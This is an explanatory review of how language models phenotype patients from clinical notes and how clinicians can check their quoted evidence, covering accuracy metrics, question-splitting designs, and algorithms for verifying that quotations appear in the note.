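# Zero-Shot Phenotyping from Clinical Notes with Language Models: Can Clinicians Check the Explanations?

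## What does it mean to phenotype a patient from notes, and to explain the decision?

Clinical phenotyping means deciding from a patient's medical records whether the patient has a particular condition or trait, called the phenotype. A phenotype can be a disease such as asthma, an event such as heavy bleeding after a birth, or a symptom such as an unsteady walk. Someone has to write a definition of it before anyone can count patients. Records contain structured data (diagnosis codes, laboratory results, prescriptions) and free-text notes, in which clinicians describe the patient in their own words. Large language models can now read the notes, decide whether the patient has the phenotype, and quote a passage to support the decision. How much a clinician can establish by checking the quotation depends on what the definition requires and which property of the quotation they check.

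### What phenotypes are used for

Researchers need phenotypes to assemble a study population or to derive a variable for analysis, as *When algorithms infer gender* explains. *PhenoDEF*, a collection of annotated phenotype definitions from the medical literature, also lists their use in the entry criteria of clinical trials, the rules that trigger alerts to doctors, and the numerators and denominators of quality measures. For instance, a hospital that publishes its rate of haemorrhage after birth needs one phenotype for the denominator (a delivery took place) and another for the numerator (the mother bled heavily).

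How much a phenotyping error matters depends on how the phenotype is used. *Computable phenotypes for research using real-world data* (Conte, Schlaeger and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Utah that searched clinic records for patients with chronic low back pain. Some clinics had coded acute pain as chronic. These errors were tolerable because the search only decided who received a text message, and a physical therapist confirmed each volunteer's eligibility by phone. A phenotype that enrols patients automatically, or that counts a trial's adverse events, has no such check.

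### Why billing codes miss patients

The easiest way to find patients is to search for International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, the standard diagnosis codes that hospitals record largely for billing. Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, reviewed 280 studies that compared these codes with a better source, most often the patient's chart. In the middle half of the studies, 44.0% to 91.4% of people with the condition had the code, and 90.0% to 99.6% of people without the condition lacked it. So a code is usually decent evidence that a patient has the condition, but a missing code is often poor evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

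Before a diagnosis becomes a code, the patient has to describe the problem, the clinician has to recognise it and write it down, and the coder has to see the relevant results. Sometimes only the last step fails. In *Validity and Predictors of Medical Claims Coding*, a study funded by the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, Kuti, Richard and colleagues (2026) found 966,427 American adults whose electronic records showed a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. Only 39.4% of them had an obesity code within 60 days of the measurement. Money may matter too. *Validation of Recorded Diagnoses of Acute Kidney Injury Among Surgical Patients* reports that codes in a Japanese hospital database identified only 4.1% of kidney injuries, and suggests that one reason is that the payment system gives doctors no financial incentive to record the complication.

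### Why notes were expensive to use

The notes contain much of what the codes omit, but until recently extracting it always took a lot of skilled labour.

Chart review, in which a trained person reads the record, is the most direct way to phenotype a patient. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* puts it at 15 to 20 minutes per record, or 250 to 333 hours for 1,000 patients. A language model took 10 to 12 seconds per record, after programmers had spent 60 to 80 hours building the system. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, doctors spent about 1,025 hours reviewing 1,336 breast cancer cases by hand, roughly 46 minutes each. When a language model did the extraction, doctors spent about 96 hours on a different set of 1,734 cases, a little over three minutes each.

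Keyword rules need little computation but take a lot of work to write. A program searches for a term, perhaps discards it after a word like "no" or "denies", and counts the remaining matches. According to *Toward cross‐platform electronic health record‐driven phenotyping using Clinical Quality Language*, a good phenotype definition takes a multidisciplinary team and often several rounds of revision, and the team must then validate it, usually against a manual chart review. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* reports that most sites in eMERGE, an American research network, read 50 to 100 patients' charts to validate one algorithm. Even after validation, a rule finds only the wordings its writers foresaw. For example, a rule that searches for "ataxia", the term for loss of coordination, may miss a patient whose neurologist wrote only "clumsy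 on finger-to-nose testing".

That example comes from Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*. They also tried a trained classifier, a model that learns to assign labels from notes people have already labelled. They had 100 notes and 17 phenotypes, and trained on 80 notes at a time. The classifier did badly, and they attributed this to the shortage of examples, since several phenotypes were rare. More labels would probably have helped, but labels come from chart review, and each new phenotype needs its own set of labels.

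### Zero-shot prompting

In zero-shot prompting, the user gives the model the note, the definition of the phenotype and instructions for the answer, with no labelled examples in the prompt and no training on the task. Few-shot prompting adds some worked examples. *LLM-MINE* (2026), a system that looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias in notes, used both. Its few-shot version added three examples to each prompt, including cases where the right answer was "none". Hier and colleagues used zero-shot prompting and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same written definitions that their human annotators had.

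Labels are still necessary for finding out whether the model's decisions are any good.

### How to score the decisions

Researchers score a model against a reference standard, a set of labels made by people, who sometimes disagree. In the multiple sclerosis study, a pre-medical student and a senior neurologist each judged 17 phenotypes in 100 notes and agreed on 1,535 of the 1,700 decisions. The neurologist then settled the other 165, keeping the neurologist's original label 93 times and adopting the student's 72 times. Hier and colleagues concede that an independent committee would have been better. They later reviewed the 83 decisions where GPT-5.2 had marked a phenotype as present and the reference standard had it as absent, and judged that the model was probably right in 45 of them. A score against a reference standard therefore measures agreement with fallible readers, who may be less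 accurate than the model on some phenotypes.

Studies in this field often use five measures. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 deliveries involved a haemorrhage, and that a model marks 120 deliveries as haemorrhages, 90 of them correctly.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Of the patients marked as having the phenotype, the share who have it | 90 of 120 = 75% |
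| Recall (sensitivity) | Of the patients who have the phenotype, the share marked as having it | 90 of 100 = 90% |
| Specificity | Of the patients without the phenotype, the share marked as lacking it | 870 of 900 = 96.7% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 ÷ 1.65 = 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance: (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) | (0.960 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804) = 0.80 |

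Kappa uses the agreement expected by chance, calculated here as if the model had marked 12% of deliveries at random while 10% were true cases. The model and the true label would both be "yes" for 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.012 of deliveries and both be "no" for 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792, for a total chance agreement of 0.804.

Precision depends heavily on how common the phenotype is. Conte and colleagues describe an intensive care trial whose safety board wanted a count of new heart-rhythm disturbances. About 9% of patients had one. The team's search of the records found 42% of those patients and correctly excluded 76% of the rest. In 1,000 patients, the search would flag about 38 correctly and 218 wrongly, so roughly one flagged patient in seven would have a new disturbance (the team reported one in six). The safety team found this unacceptable, and the researchers rewrote the search.

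Kappa can be low for a rare phenotype even when two readers agree on most notes. If each reader marks 2 notes out of 100 and they never pick the same note, they agree on 96% of the notes, but their kappa is slightly below zero. Hier and colleagues found low and sometimes negative kappas for some of their rarer symptoms, although raw agreement between the two annotators never fell below 79%.

F1 has a different weakness because it doesn't distinguish missed cases from false alarms. *Zero-shot learning for clinical phenotyping* (Neves, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on 20 chronic conditions in 1,000 patients. Diagnosis codes alone had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.36, for an F1 of 0.51. Another method could reach the same F1 by finding nearly every case but raising many false alarms. Papers also calculate "macro-F1" differently. Hier and colleagues average F1 over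 their 17 phenotypes, whereas Neves and colleagues average it over the "present" and "absent" classes.

### Three forms of explanation

All five measures would be the same if the model gave absurd reasons or none. Judging the reasons requires looking at their form.

Some systems break the decision into intermediate questions, as researchers did for postpartum haemorrhage in 2023. The model might be asked "Was the delivery vaginal or caesarean?" and "How much blood did the patient lose?", and an ordinary rule then compares the volume with a threshold. The answers serve as the explanation. The last step is visible because it happens outside the model, but how the model arrived at each answer is still hidden.

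An evidence quotation is a passage that the model presents as copied word for word from the note. In the multiple sclerosis study, GPT-5.2's output for each phenotype had fields for the label, whether the phenotype was present or absent, a supporting quotation and an optional comment. Such a quotation differs from what Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls a highlight explanation. To make a highlight, a separate procedure typically scores the words of the input, for example by deleting each word and measuring how much the model's output changes. Highlighted words therefore always appear in the input, whereas a language model generates a quotation as it does any other text, with no guarantee that it matches the note.

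Free-text rationales are explanations in the model's own words. Neves and colleagues had their models answer true or false for each condition and give an explanation and a confidence level of low, medium or high. Their inputs were summaries they built from coded data, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how the models would perform on real notes. Step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer is also a free-text rationale. Unlike a quotation alone, free text can connect several facts, but it can also include things that were never in the record.

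### Four properties, and one short note

Consider an invented note about a patient who has just given birth:

> Vaginal delivery. EBL 700 mL. Hx of PPH with first delivery. Methergine given.

EBL stands for estimated blood loss, Hx for history, and PPH for postpartum haemorrhage, which is heavy bleeding after birth. Methergine is a brand name of methylergonovine, a drug that reduces bleeding by making the uterus contract. Suppose a model reads the note, decides that the patient had a postpartum haemorrhage at this delivery, and offers a quotation.

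Existence means that the quoted words occur in the note, which a text search can check. The search would find "EBL 700 mL" but not "EBL 1,700 mL". A free-text rationale such as "she needed medication to control the bleeding" can't be checked this way because it contains no quotation. It also adds a reason for the drug that is not in the note.

A quote supports a decision if its words, read in context, justify that decision under the phenotype's definition. "Hx of PPH" passes the existence check but fails the support check because the haemorrhage happened at an earlier birth. A reader who saw only those three words might well accept them because they name the condition.

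"EBL 700 mL" is harder to judge, because it supports the decision if the definition sets the threshold at 500 mL but not if it sets it at 1,000 mL. The World Health Organization's *Consolidated guidelines for the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of postpartum haemorrhage* (2025) recommend treatment at a loss of 500 mL, or at 300 mL if the pulse or blood pressure is abnormal. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, in *Practice Bulletin No. 183* (2017), sets the threshold at 1,000 mL, or at any loss that comes with signs of low blood volume. The invented note contains no pulse, blood pressure or symptoms, so a reader cannot apply the second half of either rule.

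The E marks the 700 mL as an estimate, but the World Health Organization asks for measured blood loss. *Quantification of Blood Loss Improves Detection of Postpartum Hemorrhage* (Blosser, Smith and Poole, 2021) compared deliveries before and after staff at one hospital switched from estimating blood loss to measuring it. Recorded losses of 1,000 mL or more rose from 2.1% of deliveries to 6.5%, while the transfusion rate stayed at 2.0%, which suggests that staff had been underestimating. A quotation from a note can therefore support a decision about what the clinician recorded and still leave some doubt about what happened to the patient.

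An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what drove the model's decision. Suppose the threshold for haemorrhage is 500 mL and the model quotes "EBL 700 mL". The quotation is in the note and supports the decision, but the model may have reached its answer from "Methergine given", because it learned in training that the drug and the diagnosis tend to occur together, and then added the blood loss because it looks like a good justification. The difference doesn't show on this note, since both routes lead to the same answer. On a note with "EBL 200 mL" and "Methergine given", a model that relies on the drug would report a haemorrhage that did not occur. The drug is a misleading sign because, according to the World Health Organization, staff at caesarean births often give drugs that contract the uterus before they detect significant bleeding. Hier and colleagues found that some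 of GPT-5.2's false positives came from inferring the diagnosis from medication.

Plausibility is the degree to which people find an explanation convincing, or similar to one they would give themselves. An obstetrician would probably find "EBL 700 mL" plausible regardless of what drove the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness, and that human judgement of an explanation's quality can only measure plausibility. People who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. Sun also notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy. Jacovi and Goldberg urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part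 of what the model computed, so they would ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

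## Can a phenotype be split into small questions that a clinician can check?

Some phenotypes have definitions that a clinician can check one fact at a time. For postpartum haemorrhage, a language model can find the type of delivery and the volume of blood lost, and leave the decision to a rule that people can read.

*Zero-shot interpretable phenotyping of postpartum hemorrhage using large language models* (Alsentzer, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2023) calls this design "extract-then-phenotype". Experts list the concepts that matter for the phenotype. The language model answers one question per concept about each note, and then a rule or a simple statistical model combines the answers. A clinician who doubts a decision can find the suspicious answer and compare it with the note.

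### Postpartum haemorrhage in 24 questions

The researchers had 271,081 discharge summaries from 131,284 women who gave birth at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston between 1998 and 2015. They chose 24 concepts based on the literature and discussions with physicians. They turned 23 of these into yes/no questions about conditions, drugs and procedures, such as whether the summary mentions a hysterectomy. For the remaining concept, the prompt asked for the estimated blood loss.

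The researchers used Flan-T5-XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters that a hospital can run on its own computers. Most summaries were too long for the model, so they cut each one into overlapping pieces and counted a concept as present if the model answered "yes" for any piece. The prompts contained no worked examples, but they used 50 labelled notes to choose among one to five wordings for each concept.

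The rule counted a delivery as a haemorrhage if the mother lost more than 500 mL in a vaginal birth or more than 1,000 mL in a caesarean, which was the hospitals' definition at the time. If the model extracted different volumes from one note, the program added them together. This works when the note records separate losses. But if a note for a vaginal birth gives 400 mL in one place and 450 mL in another for the same bleeding, the total is 850 mL and the rule reports a haemorrhage that didn't happen. An obstetrician can spot this by reading the rule.

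That rule uses only two of the 24 answers. Most of the others are used to sort the haemorrhages by cause. For example, a haemorrhage is labelled "tone" (the uterus failed to contract) if the note mentions uterine atony or any of three drugs that make the uterus contract, including methylergonovine. The inference from drug to cause is written in a rule, so a clinician can object to it.

### How good were the answers?

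To score the answers, the researchers annotated 1,175 summaries by hand. All came from patients with a haemorrhage code, so that rare concepts would appear more often. The model reached an F1 of at least 0.75 on 21 of the 23 yes/no concepts and more than 0.9 on 12 of them. Keyword patterns did about as well on simple concepts such as drug names, but the model did significantly better on nine concepts, including coagulation disorders, which doctors describe in many different ways. The model found 74.5% of the recorded blood losses, and 90.5% of the values it returned were correct.

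The rule identified 2,270 deliveries across all the summaries. The researchers checked the blood loss and delivery type in 300 of the summaries it had marked as positive and confirmed 285, a precision of 0.95. This shows that the model usually extracted the two facts correctly, but precision doesn't measure how many haemorrhages the pipeline missed. The rule can't identify a haemorrhage when the note records "PPH" without a volume.

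Of the 285 confirmed cases, 148 had no haemorrhage code under one published list of codes and 136 had none under another, so a code search would have missed roughly half. The paper's abstract describes this as finding 47% more patients than codes do, but on the second list codes would have found 149 patients, and the additional 136 are an increase of 91%. Neither percentage fairly compares the two methods overall, because the sample contains no patients whom only the codes would have found.

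The model did worst on the yes/no concept of uterine rupture, a rare emergency in which the wall of the uterus tears. It found all five true cases in the test set but also raised nine false alarms, for a precision of 0.357. Most of the false alarms came from notes that used "rupture" for the rupture of membranes, when the waters break in normal labour. The model also often confused two procedures for clearing the uterus, manual removal of the placenta and curettage.

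These errors have different consequences under the written rules. Both clearing procedures fall under the cause "tissue", so confusing one with the other doesn't change the label. But a false "yes" for uterine rupture is enough to label a haemorrhage as "trauma".

A clinician who saw the words "rupture of membranes" would catch the mistake in seconds. But the researchers capped the model's output at five tokens (words or parts of words), which is enough for "yes", "no" or a number and far too short for most useful quotations. The system is interpretable because each answer concerns a concept that a clinician understands, but the clinician still has to search the note to find out why the model said "yes".

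The wording of the question matters too. The question for methylergonovine was whether the summary mentions the drug, but in the rule a "yes" counts as evidence that the patient received it. A note that staff avoided the drug because of high blood pressure would also count as a mention. Precision for this concept was 0.961, so such cases were probably uncommon, but a clinician reviewing the system would need to see the prompt as well as the concept's name.

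### Changing the definition later

Once the answers are in a database, anyone can apply a new rule to them without running the model again. For example, adopting the American threshold of 1,000 mL for every delivery would change only one number in the rule, and it would reverse the decision on the invented note with a loss of 700 mL. Alsentzer and colleagues present this flexibility as a major advantage of the design.

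It works only when the new definition uses facts the model has already extracted. The World Health Organization's threshold of 300 mL applies only when the pulse or blood pressure is abnormal, and none of the 24 concepts covers either. Someone would have to write new questions, test them and run them over every summary, but the old answers would remain usable.

### Weights instead of a rule

Experts may know which facts matter but not how much each should count. Researchers can then fit a linear model, which learns a weight for each answer from labelled patients. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) developed this version in *CHiLL* at about the same time, also with Flan-T5-XXL. For one task, a radiologist wrote 105 questions about chest X-ray reports, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?", and linear models combined the answers to predict 12 labels.

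Because the weights were visible, the radiologist could compare them with medical knowledge. Most of those reviewed for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, made sense, but one did not. "Apical lucency" suggests air around the lung, which can cause atelectasis, yet the model counted it as evidence against atelectasis. The researchers suspect that radiologists who find air around the lung, a potential emergency, often don't report the less important collapse, which would mean the weight reflected their reporting habits.

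McInerney and colleagues also warn that some questions explain nothing. If the task is to predict death in hospital, the answer to "Is the patient at risk of death?" will probably be useful for prediction, but the question only restates the task. They recommend questions whose answers a reader can verify in the record.

### An 18-item rubric for opioid use disorder

No single measurement identifies opioid use disorder, and the evidence for it may be scattered across many notes. In *A Rubric-Guided Large Language Model Solution for Opioid Use Disorder Computable Phenotyping*, Lyu, Pardo and colleagues (2026) adapted physician-written rules into 18 yes/no items. These include documented heroin use, a urine test positive for fentanyl, medication treatment for the disorder, and naloxone (a drug that reverses opioid overdoses) given before arrival at hospital. Several items distinguish confirmed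 from suspected behaviour.

The researchers gave the notes to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which marked each item as met or not met and quoted supporting text for each item it marked as met. A logistic regression then converted the 18 answers into a probability that the patient had the disorder. The regression was trained on labelled patients, so the complete system isn't zero-shot, even though the extraction prompt contained no examples.

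To produce the labels, two physicians at the University of Florida reviewed the charts of 300 patients whose records already contained some sign of opioids, such as a prescription or a laboratory result. They judged that 68 had the disorder and 185 did not. They could not decide about the other 47, whom the researchers left out of the scoring. This probably raises every method's score, since the excluded patients are likely the hardest to classify.

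The researchers repeatedly trained on about four-fifths of the 253 remaining patients and tested on the rest. They also tried automatic prompt optimisation, in which a language model proposes new wordings and a program keeps whichever scores best on the training patients.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes | 0.662 | 0.719 | 0.466 | 0.545 |
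| Machine learning on coded data and terms extracted from notes | 0.770 | 0.823 | 0.626 | 0.686 |
| gpt-oss-120b asked directly | 0.775 | 0.602 | 0.415 | 0.536 |
| 18 items, original prompt | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.700 | 0.755 |
| 18 items, optimised prompt | 0.858 | 0.867 | 0.715 | 0.774 |

Most of the improvement over direct questioning came from fewer false alarms. In a group of this size, the model questioned directly would find about 53 of the 68 patients with the disorder and wrongly flag about 74 of the 185 without it. The best rubric system would find about 58 and wrongly flag about 25.

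### How the weights combine the items

A logistic regression adds a constant to the weights of all the items that are met. It then turns the sum, z, into a probability with the formula p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). Lyu and colleagues did not publish their weights, so the weights below are invented, and so is the patient:

> Home meds: Suboxone. Followed by pain clinic. Requests early refill, ?drug-seeking.

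Suboxone is a brand of buprenorphine combined with naloxone. Doctors usually prescribe it for opioid use disorder, but some patients take buprenorphine for chronic pain. Suppose the model does not account for the pain clinic and infers that this patient has the disorder.

| Item | Model's answer | Quotation | Weight | Added to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Documented heroin use | Not met | | +1.5 | 0 |
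| Confirmed opioid misuse | Met | "Suboxone" | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Opioid use disorder under active treatment | Met | "Suboxone" | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Medication treatment for opioid use disorder | Met | "Suboxone" | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Possible drug-seeking behaviour | Met | "?drug-seeking" | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The sum is 0.9, which gives a probability of 71%. With a cut-off of 50%, the system reports that the patient has the disorder. A clinician who notices the pain clinic can correct the answers and recalculate. Correcting only the medication item lowers the probability to 52%, still above the cut-off. Correcting all three items that rest on "Suboxone" lowers it to 12%.

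The overlap in this example comes from the study, where prompt optimisation broadened "confirmed opioid misuse" to include a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, its diagnosis codes, heroin or fentanyl use, and buprenorphine treatment for the disorder. Heroin use and medication treatment already had their own items. When items usually occur together, a regression divides their combined weight among them, so one item's weight is a poor guide to how much it matters by itself. The broadened item also comes close to asking whether the patient has the phenotype, a kind of question McInerney and colleagues advise against. Despite these problems, prompt optimisation raised F1 from 0.755 to 0.774.

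### The untested quotations

Lyu and colleagues did not count how many of the quotations appeared in the notes, or ask anyone whether they supported the items. They also did not score the 18 answers, because the physicians had labelled each patient as a whole. The haemorrhage study reports a score for every concept but gives no quotations.

The good F1 can't replace such an evaluation, because the regression never receives the quotations. Prompt optimisation also selected for F1, so it didn't reward accurate quotation.

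Lyu and colleagues write in their introduction that the system links text evidence to its decisions "through the LLM's attention mechanism", but their experiments don't test this. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. They did not measure it or alter the evidence to see whether the answers changed. The final decision also comes from a logistic regression, which has no attention mechanism.

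Publishing the weights would have let readers look for items that predict the disorder for bad reasons. In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) looked for such items in models that predict 221 phenotypes from CT scans. One phrase about calcium in the aorta and coronary arteries was the top-ranked observation for 20 phenotypes, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Calcification may well be a sign of age, which would make it useful for prediction, but it is not evidence of depression. When they allowed only observations that clinicians had specified, average performance on the 86 phenotypes they tested did not fall. This is encouraging for designs in which experts choose the questions, but it may not carry over from scans to notes.

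### Does splitting improve the decision?

The gap between 0.774 and 0.536 is too large to attribute to splitting alone. The rubric system had a physician-provided list of relevant evidence, an optimised prompt, and weights and a cut-off fitted to labelled patients. The model that was asked directly had none of these. A fairer test would give that model the same 18 items in the prompt, ask for a single decision, and tune the prompt on the same patients.

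Direct questioning did much better in another study. In *Computable Structured Phenotype Versus Large Language Model Identification of Opioid Use Disorder*, Molina, Fenton and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 whether emergency patients in San Francisco had the disorder, using a prompt they had refined on 10 encounters. After weighting to match the whole department, they estimated a sensitivity of 0.81, a specificity of 0.996 and a precision of 0.92.

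Most emergency patients have nothing to do with opioids and are easy to rule out, so the specificity can't be compared with the one from Florida. But the sample also included 85 patients whom a rule-based search had wrongly flagged, some of them because they took methadone or buprenorphine for chronic pain. The model produced only nine false positives in total. Even if all nine were in this group, it correctly ruled out 76 of the 85, or 89%, compared with 60% for the directly questioned model in Florida. The models, notes and definitions all differed, so this doesn't show which design is better, but it suggests that 0.536 is a weak baseline.

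Splitting can also reduce accuracy. Woo, Zighelboim and colleagues (2025) tried to predict haemorrhage before labour began in *Predicting Postpartum Hemorrhage Using Clinical Features Extracted With Large Language Models*. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A model trained to predict directly from the notes had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80, while using extracted answers combined with coded data gave 0.76 to 0.78. Prediction differs from phenotyping because the outcome can't yet be in the notes, and useful hints may lie outside any list of questions.

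*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) compared direct questioning with a regression on 10 yes/no features, using tasks outside medicine. The regression was more accurate on credit risk (69.0% against 50.7%) and slightly more accurate on classifying emotions (41.0% against 38.7%), but less accurate on sorting news by topic (81.3% against 89.7%). The researchers conclude that features help most when a category's name doesn't make its boundaries clear. This is probably true of many phenotypes, since two hospitals can define the same name differently. But these features, too, were tuned on labelled examples, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one in Florida.

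### What the small questions leave hidden

Each answer still comes from an opaque model. The haemorrhage rule applies its threshold correctly even when the model has extracted the wrong volume.

An answer can also depend on the wrong part of the note. Suppose a note says "PPH" and gives no cause, and the model answers "yes" to uterine atony because atony often causes haemorrhage. That answer repeats the diagnosis instead of reporting a finding about the uterus. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this problem, task leakage, as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), which means that the model's answer is more informative about the label than the true fact would be. Here C is the true value of the concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, Y is the final label, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

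Probabilities can leak more information than yes/no answers. CHiLL used the model's probability of "yes" as each feature's value, and switching to yes/no answers lowered AUROC by 0.023 to 0.088. Probabilities may have helped partly by capturing uncertainty about the concept and partly by carrying information about the rest of the report, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Asking the questions separately might help. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model break general-knowledge questions into subquestions and answer each one without seeing the original. Misleading hints in the original question, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, then reduced accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 11.3 points for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Without the hints, the method was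 less accurate than step-by-step reasoning (81.8% against 86.0%). It protected against hints because the model answered the subquestions without them. In phenotyping, the model needs the note to answer any of the questions, so its input usually still includes any misleading drug name or old diagnosis.

A second language model may also be a weak check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several models that graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against lists of criteria. Where two classifier-like models made their most confident errors, more than 85% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with about half if the mistakes had been independent. If clinical models behave similarly, two of them could both report a ruptured uterus when the note records only that the waters broke.

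## Is the quoted evidence really in the note?

A program can check in seconds whether quotations like those from the opioid rubric are in the notes. The check is worth running because language models sometimes alter or invent quotations.

### Why a copied passage can change

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the prompt and what it has written so far, and the software selects one. In the middle of a quotation, the note's next token usually has a very high probability, but the other tokens' probabilities are never zero. The risk of an error grows with the length of the quotation. If a model copied each token correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it would reproduce a 20-token quotation exactly 0.99^20 ≈ 82% of the time. At 0.999 per token, it would do so 98% of the time.

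Clinical notes are probably harder for a model to copy exactly than ordinary text. Li, Burre and colleagues (2026), in *EviGen*, point out that notes are full of abbreviations and specialised terms. That style is rare in pretraining text, and later training for readability often suppresses it. So a model may write "history" where the note has "hx", or correct a misspelling it was supposed to copy.

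Outright invention probably has a different cause. Once a model has written that the patient has the phenotype, the prompt calls for a supporting passage, and the model is likely to produce a typical one even if the note doesn't contain it. Invented evidence therefore tends to be medically plausible, so a clinician can recognise it only by checking the note.

Karacan, Di Eugenio and colleagues (2026) report both failures in *Implicit Framing in Obstetric Counseling Notes*. They needed to identify women with a repeat caesarean who could reasonably have attempted a vaginal birth, which depends partly on how surgeons cut the uterus last time. They told two Llama models to copy the relevant sentences word for word, then reviewed every extract that a text search couldn't find in the notes. With the 70-billion-parameter model and a short prompt, all of these unmatched extracts were accurate paraphrases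 or corrected typing errors. With the 8-billion-parameter model and a long prompt, more than 40% of the outputs on two of the three topics had unsupported content. The smaller model did much worse with the long prompt than with the short one, even though the long prompt repeated the instruction to copy verbatim and added examples.

### The existence check as an algorithm

A program can compare a quotation with the note without interpreting either. A reasonable version works like this:

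1. Make a copy of the note and of the quotation in which every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks becomes a single space. Record where each remaining character stood in the original note.
2. Search the copied note for the exact quotation. An empty quotation fails.
3. If the search succeeds, store the start and end positions in the original note. If the words occur more than once, store every position.
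4. If the search fails, find the passage that is closest to the quotation and calculate how similar they are. Above a chosen threshold, record a near match, and keep it separate from the exact ones.
5. Below the threshold, reject the quotation. Then flag the decision for a person, or ask the model again.

In the invented birth note from earlier, which begins "Vaginal delivery. EBL 700 mL.", the quotation "EBL 700 mL" occupies characters 19 to 28. The software can use those positions to highlight the quotation in the full note, so the clinician sees the surrounding text. Storing every position matters for short quotations such as "PPH", which might occur once in the history and again in an account of today's delivery. The model's output doesn't show which occurrence it refers to.

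Researchers disagree about how much to normalise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, also ignore capital letters and treat different kinds of dash and quotation mark as the same. Karacan and colleagues removed all punctuation. This is risky in clinical text, where "?PPH" means someone suspects a haemorrhage, but matches "PPH" once the question mark is removed. If the program deletes decimal points, a haemoglobin of 7.5 also matches one of 75.

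### How a lenient match loses the word "no"

Approximate matching is there to rescue quotations with harmless changes. Suppose a note says "Patient had no postpartum haemorrhage after delivery of the placenta", and the model quotes this sentence without the "no". The exact search fails, so the program moves on to the closest passage. One common score is

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits ÷ length of the longer string).

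The two strings differ by three characters ("n", "o" and a space), and the longer one is 68 characters long. Their similarity is 1 − 3 ÷ 68 = 0.96, so a quotation that reverses the meaning of the note passes the 0.90 threshold.

| Words in the note | Model's quotation | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient had no postpartum haemorrhage after delivery of the placenta | Patient had postpartum haemorrhage after delivery of the placenta | 3 | 0.96 |
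| EBL 700 mL | EBL 1,700 mL | 2 | 0.83 |
| Pt w/ PPH, EBL 1500 | Patient with PPH, EBL 1500 | 8 | 0.69 |

The only harmless change has the lowest score because the score counts characters regardless of meaning, so no threshold can accept that change and reject the other two. A score that measures the share of the quotation's words that appear in the note in the same order is even worse, because it gives the quotation without "no" nine out of nine.

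*OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that judges whether research papers are original, accepts a quotation when its matching score exceeds 0.6. It withdraws a judgement that a paper isn't new if none of the supporting evidence passes this check. That is a sensible response to a failed check, but a threshold that low would be dangerous for clinical notes.

A safer design could reject any near match that adds, drops or changes a negation, a number or an expression of doubt, however high the overall score. It could also show the clinician the note's wording instead of the model's.

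Allowing ellipses creates a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues accept a shortened quotation if its fragments appear in the source in the right order. Under that rule, "Patient reports ... heroin use since 2019" would match a note containing "Patient reports feeling well and denies heroin use since 2019".

Exact matching would reject both the missing "no" and the ellipsis. But it would accept "postpartum haemorrhage after delivery of the placenta", because those words appear in the note directly after "no". Finding that error requires a support check.

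### How often models misquote

The best recent models rarely misquote clean text. Zhang and colleagues had 14 models answer 222 questions using guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and support each claim with a verbatim quotation. Gemini 3.8 Flash copied all 682 of its quotations exactly. Claude Opus 5 produced 1,065, of which 99.5% were exact and the rest differed only in formatting. For eleven of the models, at least 94.5% of quotations passed a check that allows some normalising. The other three, all smaller models, had pass rates between 66.2% and 78.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a pass rate of 69.0%, but only 44.8% of its quotations were exact, so its result depends heavily on how much normalising the check allows.

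Results were much worse on real patient records in experiments by Li and colleagues, who asked models to predict outcomes such as a later diagnosis of autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each explanation had five quotations and passed only if all five were in the notes the model cited for them. The children's records averaged more than 100,000 tokens. When Llama 3.1 70B received the full record, 43.2% of its explanations passed for autism and 30.3% for ADHD. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 18.7% and 8.9%.

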